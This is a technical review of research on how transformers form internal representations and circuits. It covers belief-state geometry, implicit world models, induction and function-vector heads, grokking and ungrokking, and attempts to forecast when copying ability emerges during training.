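Ideal updating processes tokens one at a time, but an attention layer gathers information from all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues changed the equations to account for this. They report that the new equations predict the intermediate shapes in detail, along with the attention patterns and the vectors the network uses to represent tokens. Experiments could therefore contradict the theory in many more ways than if it predicted only a single fractal.

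Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of two geometries a transformer learns. They combined five independent processes, each with three dimensions of hidden state, and gave the network a single token for each combination of outputs. A network could track every combination of hidden states together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five processes separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Both allow perfect prediction. The researchers expected the network to track the processes separately, and the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in its activations fell to about 10 during training. Tracking every combination would have required 135 dimensions to reach the same threshold. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the outcome.

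The theory has also passed a test on ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had no special training for this and had to learn each process from the sequence. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, but failed on shuffled or random belief states. Targeted edits to the part of the activations that the probe reads left predictions about as accurate as before, but inserting an unrelated belief state there made the predictions much worse.

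Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, so the result doesn't show how often language models form belief states in general. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did worse than the others and on some processes predicted no better than a rule that uses only the last token. Even the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last three to five tokens. A probe might partly be reconstructing belief states from recent tokens stored in the activations. But for most models and processes, a separate readout trained on the activations predicted the next token better than the model's own output, so the activations held predictive information that the output didn't use.

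All of these tests require a known process. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of interacting agents, explains that researchers specify the process, compute the geometry exactly and check whether it appears in the network. Nobody can write down the process behind ordinary text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect it to have far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its belief states in a way the theory doesn't yet specify.

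### Good routes from an incoherent map

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys between real pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the origin and destination, followed by turns such as "N" or "SW", and the model had to predict the next turn. They built three training sets, each using a different method to generate the routes.

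The models planned routes well, but Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models kept track of location. A model that does so should allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and different ones after routes that reach different intersections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes one such measure. Among continuations that are legal after only one of two routes, the measure is how often the model gives them a probability above 0.01 after that route and below 0.01 after the other. The true street map scores 1 on all of these measures.

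The models' implicit maps were incoherent. The map the researchers reconstructed from each model's outputs looked little like Manhattan. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours. The detour failure matters more than the strange maps because it shows that a test of ordinary journeys can miss a serious weakness.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. Planets obey Newton's laws, so a model that has learned to predict orbits might have learned those laws. The researchers tested this by repeatedly fitting models to small artificial datasets consistent with the laws and examining how they extended each one to new cases, rather than by reading the models' activations. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to give answers that depend on the quantities in Newton's equations,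 such as positions, velocities and masses. The models predicted orbits well but did not extend the new data in this way.

This method and probing test different things, because a model might store a planet's velocity in a form that a probe can read without using it to learn a new task. The result is therefore compatible with the findings on Othello, but it does show that a model can predict a system well without acquiring knowledge that transfers to other questions about it.

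### Does training reward a complete model?

Training rewards a world model only as far as it improves predictions. Suppose a taxi model loses track of its location only after unusual routes, which account for one turn in 100,000, and its loss is 3 nats higher on each of those turns. Fixing the error would lower its average loss by 0.00003 nats. A forced detour puts the model in the kind of situation that was rare in training.

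The orbits are an even clearer case, because representing the force on a planet would barely help a model predict its path. If the Earth had twice its mass and an orbit of the same size, the sun would pull on it twice as hard, but the year would be only about 47 seconds shorter.

Othello-GPT takes shortcuts too. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the layer where the network first had the whole board right with the layer where it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it often had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. They suspect that simpler rules are enough when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

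Others question whether the taxi results show an incoherent map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that a map reconstructed from outputs can't distinguish a bad map from a good one that the model misuses, for example because it tracks its location incorrectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with 48 narrow layers instead of the 12 wide ones in the smaller original model, and found that depth helped a great deal while width hardly mattered. Both networks have about 85 million parameters, excluding their vocabularies, by a standard estimate (12 × layers × width²). Some of the original failure may therefore come from the network's design rather than from training it to predict the next turn.

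These replies are plausible, but they make the world-model explanation harder to refute. A defender can count a complete model as a success and explain fragments by saying that training rewarded only fragments. The belief-state theory has the same weakness, because it describes ideal predictors and real networks are never quite ideal. To make either claim testable, a defender would have to say beforehand which distinctions the network will keep, for example by calculating how much each would reduce the loss.

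### From contents to timing

Most of this evidence comes from fully trained networks. Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT represented the board internally, but the world-model explanation didn't predict how many training games it would take for that representation to appear. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did examine a network during training and found that the fractal became more accurate as the loss fell. They didn't predict how quickly this would happen, and because the two improved together, the result doesn't show which came first.

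Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues came closer with a claim about the order in which networks learn. When they made the five processes slightly dependent on one another, tracking them separately no longer allowed perfect prediction. The networks still learned to track them separately at first, and used more dimensions only later. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) used a related theory to calculate how loss falls as a model reads more of a sequence. They also reproduced, in experiments on artificial data, the sudden drop in training loss that accompanies induction heads. Researchers already knew about that drop, so reproducing it is not an advance prediction of its timing.

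It is also unclear how accurate a world model has to be before an ability appears. The Othello network trained on championship games chose a legal move about 95% of the time, although the best probe misread 9.4% of squares, or about six per board. Someone who waited until a probe could read the board almost perfectly before predicting legal moves would have made the prediction too late.

A forecaster could study small networks, where she might find that legal moves become reliable soon after probe error falls below 15%, and register that rule as a prediction for new training runs. But she can do this only because she already knows to probe for the state of the Othello board. For an ability that no model has yet shown, she would first have to work out which internal state it depends on. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's experience with "black" and "white" shows that a sensible guess can easily miss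 a representation that is already there.

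## Circuit formation: experiments that intervene

According to the circuit explanation, an ability appears during training when the components behind it form. Researchers can test this by changing a network's design, its training or its internal signals and checking whether the ability changes too. Probing a finished network can't test it, because the claim is about training. Researchers have studied the induction circuit, which copies patterns from earlier in a text, more closely than any other.

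### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after the nonsense sequence "zib fox tam zib". The best guess is "fox", because "fox" followed "zib" earlier. The model can't have learned this pair in training, so it has to use the sequence itself.

An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys match the query. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers:

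1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The second position now holds "fox, preceded by zib", the third "tam, preceded by fox" and the fourth "zib, preceded by tam".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the fourth position computes a query that matches "preceded by zib". Only the second position has such a key, so the head attends there and raises the probability of "fox".

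A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because nothing at the position of "fox" connects it with "zib" until the first head has acted. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that three adjustable numbers are enough to build the circuit in a simplified two-layer transformer. One controls attention to the previous token, one controls the matching, and one controls the output. When they trained only these three numbers, the circuit formed slightly faster than usual.

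### The jump in copying

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there, which means the typical probability on the true token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

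Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no induction heads and no jump. The errors also changed as expected from a copying circuit. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

All of this is correlation, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

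$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key for "fox" can now contain "zib" without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads are behind the jump, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both things happened.

The first prediction was a good test. Two layers allow many computations that one layer doesn't, and if the jump had depended on some other computation, smearing the keys would not have produced the jump. However, the paper reports the prediction together with its outcome, and its experiments with this change cover only one- and two-layer models, with one training run each.

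The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time in small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had ordinary neural-network layers between the attention layers, they considered the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning to be only suggestive.

Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, so the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning in those models rested on timing and on their resemblance to small models. The timing was coarse because they saved only about 15 checkpoints per large model, each after twice as many steps as the last, and roughly one fell inside the window. They also found induction heads in a large model that helped with translation and with sorting phrases into categories.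 This shows that such heads can do more than copy, but not how much of in-context learning they account for. They acknowledged these limits and suggested that other circuits that combine layers might form at the same time.

### Other heads do much of the few-shot learning

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean solving a new case after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a second kind of head that matters here, one whose output acts as a compact description of the task. Adding that output to the model's activations can make the model name a country's capital, for instance, without any examples in the prompt. Some of these function-vector heads are also induction heads, but others do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

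Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then disabled different groups of heads by replacing their outputs with an average value.

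Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, provided they left intact the heads that also scored in the top 2% as function-vector heads. Disabling induction heads had seemed more harmful before they made this exclusion. Disabling function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when they left the top induction heads intact. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

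The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did. So the 2022 result mostly holds for this measure, but it doesn't extend to few-shot tasks in larger models.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on right answers and selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. But they used 26 tasks to select the heads and 19 different tasks to test them, so the result isn't just due to heads suiting the tasks used to choose them.

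However, function-vector heads can't explain when few-shot learning starts. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, about when induction heads appeared, whereas function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order in models with 3 billion parameters. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction heads help models develop function-vector heads, and suggest removing induction heads during training to test this.

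### Training without a reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with a modified loss that ignored any token an induction head could have predicted from an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. At the end of training, the modified model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

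The modified model could still solve few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". On 34 tasks of this kind, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the modified one 19.5%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the modified model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training, although the modified model never had the usual jump in copying.

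A control run supports this interpretation. Accuracy on random repetition at step 5,000 was 13.3% when Şahin and colleagues ignored the induction-predictable tokens, but 93.5% when they ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. The ordinary model's accuracy was 93.7%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can develop only after a sharp jump in copying. Few-shot learning may still need some induction heads, since the modified model still had some, though they were fewer and weaker. The main comparison used a single seed, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

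### Suppressing a structure while the model learns

Disabling a component in a finished model shows that the model depends on it now. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, this doesn't show that the component's formation caused the ability to develop. The component might be left over from early training, and other parts of the network might have come to depend on it since. *Position* (2026) argues that most research on circuits describes structures but neglects why they arose.

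Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran a more direct test on BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Their results may not carry over to models that predict the next token. During training, some of BERT's heads abruptly began to attend from a word to its grammatical relatives, for example from a verb to its object. Soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

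To find out whether the model needed the pattern, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here L_words is the usual loss, D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

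| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but it would be safer to call it helpful. Guessing gives 0.5 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, and the researchers say that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have harmed the models in other ways, because it discourages attention between related words even when a model would use that attention for something other than grammar.

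Rewarding the pattern didn't improve grammar and made the overall loss much worse. Briefly suppressing it helped slightly, but the advantage faded with longer training. So strengthening the pattern, or making it form earlier, doesn't reliably improve ability. Across ordinary seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the pattern's strength and the model's abilities, so measuring it would not have helped predict which seed would turn out better.

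### Giving an earlier checkpoint the later attention patterns

If an ability is delayed because a circuit is missing, supplying the circuit should make the ability appear earlier. Baherwani and colleagues tried this on the 50 Pythia runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They used four tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence.

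They count an ability as having emerged if, at the final checkpoint, the model gives the correct next token y* a higher probability than any other token after a prompt x. The point of emergence is the first training step t at which

$$\arg\max_{y}\; p_t(y \mid x) = y^*$$

This definition applies to a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose it partly because different prompts for the same task become solvable at different times, so the time they find for one prompt isn't when the model becomes able to do the task in general.

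Their method is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values during a run with values from another run. They took the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and the one just before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier model, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the recorded one. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then patched the top heads together, up to 16 at once. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

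The researchers selected and tested the heads on the same prompt, so the result probably overstates how well those heads would work on other prompts. It still supports the claim that, on that prompt, the earlier model could mostly produce the right answer once the selected heads attended to the right places. Sixteen heads are also a third of all the heads in the model with 70 million parameters, compared with 4% in the model with 410 million.

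Baherwani and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the selection on other prompts for the copying task. Across seven seeds of the largest model, two prompts shared an average of about 6 of their 16 selected heads, compared with the one or two expected from random selection. The overlap ranged from 2 to 10 heads across seeds. The heads are therefore specific partly to the task and partly to the prompt. Selecting heads on one set of prompts and patching them on another, as Yin and Steinhardt did with tasks, would show how much of the recovery carries over.

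Even then, patching would show that the earlier model lacked a good way to locate the right token, but not which parameter change supplied one. When a copying head attends to the right token, its attention pattern already contains the location of the answer, and the later model may have needed many changed components to compute that location.

### Tasks where the right attention pattern is known

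Baherwani and colleagues avoided these difficulties with artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a row of input bits and has to produce a row of output bits, each indicating whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The researchers chose which input bits determine each output bit, so they knew exactly where the model should attend.

With 8 bits in a row, models learned the task however many old bits each new bit depended on. With 16, they had the most trouble when each new bit depended on about half of the old ones. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on one old bit or on all of them. The number of ways to choose the old bits follows the same pattern. There are 70 ways to choose half of 8 bits, 12,870 for half of 16 and about 600 million for half of 32, but only one way to choose them all. The sparsest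 pattern, in which each new bit depends on one old bit, was among the easiest to learn, so the paper's title is too simple in suggesting that sparse patterns are hard to learn.

The second task used rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends only on three neighbouring cells in the row before. This pattern is simple at any row length, but longer rows delayed learning, and the models made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells. When the researchers pushed attention towards the relevant cells during training, the delay shrank to about 100 steps at every length.

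This is better causal evidence than the Pythia patching because the intervention acts during learning and the right pattern comes from the task instead of a later checkpoint. But it applies only to patterns based on position. An induction head's attention depends on which tokens match, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that patterns of this kind may behave differently.

### Grokking as a test of prediction

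Most of these experiments began with an ability or structure that researchers had already seen. A theory of circuit formation would be more convincing if it predicted behaviour nobody had seen. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right.

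Their main task was addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. A network can memorize the answers to its training pairs, or it can learn a method that works for all 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and other researchers had already found that trained networks use such a method, in which they represent the numbers as angles and add them.

The explanation depends on weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large parameters:

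$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it can favour the right answers strongly with small parameters. The network learns to memorize first because that is quicker. If the general circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can then lower the penalty without losing accuracy by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorized answers. Accuracy on new examples rises late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

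Efficiency also depends on the size of the training set. A network that memorizes has to store something more for each extra example, whereas the general method already covers it. Imagine that the general circuit needs squared parameters totalling 20, and that memorizing needs 0.02 per example for equally strong answers. Memorizing is then cheaper below 1,000 examples and more expensive above. The crossover is the critical dataset size, D_crit:

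$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\times 0.02\,D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\times 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\text{crit}} = 1{,}000$$

The strength of weight decay, α, cancels out. It can affect how long grokking takes, but not which circuit is cheaper.

Varma and colleagues used this to predict a new behaviour, which they called ungrokking. If a network has learned the general method and then continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing, even though it already gets every example in the subset right. Researchers already knew that networks forget old skills when they train on new material, but this prediction was more specific, because the loss of ability should set in sharply around one dataset size, and that size should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

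Both predictions held. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on new examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers saw ungrokking on further tasks, and on most of them the threshold again did not depend on weight decay. They also confirmed the assumption behind the argument. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger parameter values as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general method did not.

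The other new behaviour was semi-grokking, a late rise to a middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least six of 200 runs near the critical size showed it clearly, and one of them ended at 83% accuracy. This is much weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't require it, since one circuit could also have dominated completely. The researchers also suspect that many of the partial successes would have become complete with more training.

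The theory doesn't predict the critical size, which has to be measured in experiments and depends on how training starts. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general method kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Grokking can also happen without weight decay. Their explanation doesn't cover this case, though they suggest that some other pressure towards simpler solutions may replace weight decay.

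Still, ungrokking is the best example so far of a circuit theory predicting a new behaviour. The example comes from a one-layer transformer with two competing solutions to one problem. A language model has many circuits that form at different speeds, and Varma and colleagues don't expect them to divide so cleanly into two competing solutions.

### Predicting that a circuit will form

Evidence that a circuit causes an ability doesn't let a forecaster predict when, or whether, the circuit will form. Baherwani and colleagues knew which missing attention patterns to supply only because they could copy them from a later checkpoint that already solved the prompt.

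Predicting whether and when a circuit will form requires knowing the conditions that favour it. The smeared-key experiment identified one such condition by testing the prediction that one-layer models with smeared keys would acquire a circuit they otherwise lack. The theory of grokking predicts which of two circuits will eventually prevail, but not how long this will take. Varma and colleagues say they have not explained why grokking time increases so steeply as datasets get smaller. For induction heads, Muşat and colleagues proved that formation time in their simplified model grows with the square of the context length, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits an equation to when these heads form in language models.

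Even a correct forecast of a circuit may not predict the ability people care about. The modified model of Şahin and colleagues learned few-shot tasks at the usual time without the jump in copying, so anyone using that jump as a signal that few-shot learning was about to begin would have missed it.

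## Forecasting when a capability will appear during training

Researchers have tried three main ways to forecast when an ability will appear in a new training run. They can make a prediction before the run starts using only its settings, watch for a warning sign inside the network during training, or expect the model to learn tasks in the same order as earlier models did. Much of this work concerns induction heads, because they form abruptly and researchers already know how they work.

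### Predicting from the training settings

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its parameters, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They added six Pythia models and fitted the equation

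$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form. Doubling the batch size raises N by 55% but cuts the number of updates by 23%, because each update uses twice as much text. Doubling the context raises N by 30% and cuts the number of updates by 35%. Model size had no detectable effect, though the 95% interval still allows a model ten times as large to need anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more.

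The equation's values correlate with the observed ones at r = 0.986. This measures fit rather than prediction, because Aoyama and colleagues used all 35 models to estimate the constants. The correlation is also higher because of the choice of units. Both the fitted and observed token counts equal a number of updates multiplied by B × C, and B × C ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A rule that assigned every model the same number of updates would therefore also correlate strongly with the data.

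A harder test was to fit the constants to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven, repeating this until every model had been left out once. R² on the left-out models was between 0.77 and 0.93. That is still good, but the six Pythia models all have the same batch and context size, so when one was left out, the fit usually still included a near-duplicate.

The equation predicts the same emergence time for every seed. This loses little accuracy in these experiments, since the standard deviation across three seeds was about 2% to 16%, depending on the settings.

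It also gives a date for runs in which induction heads never form. With a batch size and context of 16, it puts their formation at about 9 million tokens, but none had formed after a billion. Aoyama and colleagues left such runs out of the fit and studied separately what a text must contain for the heads to form. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token repeats an earlier one (p_A) and how often the same next token follows it again (p_B). From 60 models they estimated the boundary

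$$p_B = 0.156\,p_A^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the heads should form when the old continuation recurs at least 37% of the time. In experiments with that share of repeats, they formed when the continuation recurred 30% of the time but not when it recurred 20% of the time. A forecaster would need both the equation for whether the heads will form and the equation for when.

A longer context may not always reduce the training needed. Under the equation fitted by Aoyama and colleagues, multiplying the context by ten cuts the number of updates to about a quarter, but in the simplified transformer that Muşat and colleagues analysed, it multiplies training time by 100. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more to learn from at each update, including more repeated pairs. In the simplified task, the model predicts one answer per sequence whatever its length, so a longer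 sequence only adds wrong items to search through. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of later formation at the largest contexts in their runs, and they suspect that their equation stops working once the benefits of extra text level off.

### When does copying begin?

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, so the equation gives

$$N = e^{13.26}\times 1{,}024^{0.63}\times 2{,}048^{0.38} \approx 0.8 \text{ billion tokens}$$

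or about 390 updates. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested the public checkpoints of five small Pythia models on random sequences that repeat. At 1.07 billion tokens, repetition lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 9.7 nats. The ability to copy therefore appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, later than the equation seems to imply.

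Part of the difference comes from the definition of onset. Aoyama and colleagues measured how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. They fitted three straight lines to this score over training, one each for the early flat stretch, the steep rise and the late plateau, and defined onset as the first bend. The model may still be unable to copy anything at that point, because the score is only starting to rise. But in Howe's measurements, the attention score was also close to zero at 1.07 billion tokens. If the bend is at about that checkpoint, the equation's prediction is roughly a quarter too early even under Aoyama and colleagues' definition.

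The definition of onset matters more for small batches. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation to the point where accuracy starts to rise, which requires the right token to be the model's most probable token. For Pythia, this moves the onset only to about 0.95 billion tokens. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 128, the onset moves from about 21 million tokens to 99 million. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found a similar gap on arithmetic and other simple tasks. The log-probability of the right answer got halfway to its final level 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. A forecaster who doesn't fix the definition beforehand can choose whichever onset best matches the prediction.

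Pythia was included in the fit, so its onset date was not a real prediction. A better test uses constants that Aoyama and colleagues estimated from six of their own settings, all with smaller batches than Pythia's. These constants predict Pythia's onset at about 0.7 billion tokens, roughly a third too early. That is fair for an extrapolation and close enough to help someone decide where to save checkpoints.

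The equation does much worse on the first generation of OLMo, another open model family. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because its first public checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, by which time they expected the heads to have formed. With about 4 million tokens per update and a context of 2,048, the equation predicts onset at about 1.2 billion tokens. But Howe found that repetition lowered the loss by only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, and by more than 2 nats at 12 billion. Different definitions of onset probably can't explain so large a gap. The learning rate might, because the equation omits it and Aoyama and colleagues used the same one for every model they trained.

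### An alarm inside the network

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head should form first. Howe used the previous-token head as an early warning that a model would learn to copy. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. He recorded a warning when a first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the previous token, and counted a model as able to copy once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

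The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. Models with earlier alarms also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

Howe then tried an alarm based on the training loss, choosing the threshold in hindsight to make the alarm perform as well as possible. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and its worst alarm came 25 steps after the model had learned to copy. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee advance warning, since a rule that flagged every event 100 steps after it happened would have a perfect correlation of 1.

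Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison. He reports the tie as a failure of that measure and now argues that forecasters should always report both correlation and lead time. The models' small gains at copying before the main jump did not help predict when the jump would occur (ρ = −0.03).

A useful forecast also needs a range. Howe used the first 15 seeds to calculate an interval after the alarm that should contain the start of copying 90% of the time. The interval was 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within it for all 15 remaining seeds. Before training new models, he published a fixed rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

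Ten runs are too few to check a claim of 90% coverage, since a method that is right only 70% of the time would get at least nine of ten right about 15% of the time. The two tests together are more convincing, because the same method would get at least 19 of 20 right less than 1% of the time.

These are registered forecasts, the strongest kind of evidence on the ladder described earlier. They also beat a reasonable baseline. Someone who had seen the original runs could predict that a new run with the same settings would learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If she spread her probability evenly over those 1,750 steps, each hit by a 300-step interval with 90% coverage would favour Howe's rule over her forecast by a factor of about five. However, she could make her forecast before training, while Howe's can be made only after the alarm.

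### Runs in which copying never appears

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 models in which copying could not develop. He trained ten on the same language without any repeated passages and gave the other five only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

The ten runs without repetition were an easy test. The previous-token head's score never rose above 0.061 in them, although Howe had predicted that the head would form anyway and set off false alarms. Each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so looking further back could improve a model's predictions only if passages repeated.

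Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made previous-token heads useful whether or not the model could learn to copy. As he had predicted, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had given no false alarms in the other language, although the head it monitored worked normally in both.

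To fix this, Howe required both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The improvement alone also gave some false alarms, but the combined rule gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying did develop, the rule put the runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before these runs, so he did not choose it to fit their results. But he had tried two earlier versions of the trap language that didn't work. The models couldn't learn one, and with the other, copying did not appear before training ended.

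This result shows why knowing the mechanism helps. Someone who knows that other circuits can also use a previous-token head can predict which kind of text will cause a false alarm and which second signal to add.

Howe's word "certified" is too strong for the false-alarm rate. Howe uses it because the right version of the alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs across the project, but a true rate of 8% would still have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms in 33 runs. For the trap language alone, with ten blocked runs, even a true rate of 25% would be hard to rule out.

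### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The rule that copying follows the alarm by 825 to 1,125 steps had held under two changes of setting, but Howe showed that it fails under others. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a delay of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the interval.

Looking back over 80 runs, he noticed that the alarm came after a fairly constant share of the time it took to learn copying, with a median of 84% and a range from 74% to 90%. This suggests the rule

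$$t_{\text{copying}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe had found this pattern after the fact, so he registered a new interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and tested it at a learning rate he hadn't used before. All five runs fell inside it, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23.

The new rule applies to more settings but is much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rule predicts that copying will appear between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This interval of 1,375 steps is more than four times as wide as the old one and nearly as wide as the whole range of the original 30 runs. The rule adds little for someone who already has runs with the same settings. It is more useful after a change of settings that makes the old dates irrelevant. Howe can't yet explain why the proportion is about 84%. He suggests that copying may have to compete with other things the model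 is learning, but he has not tested this.

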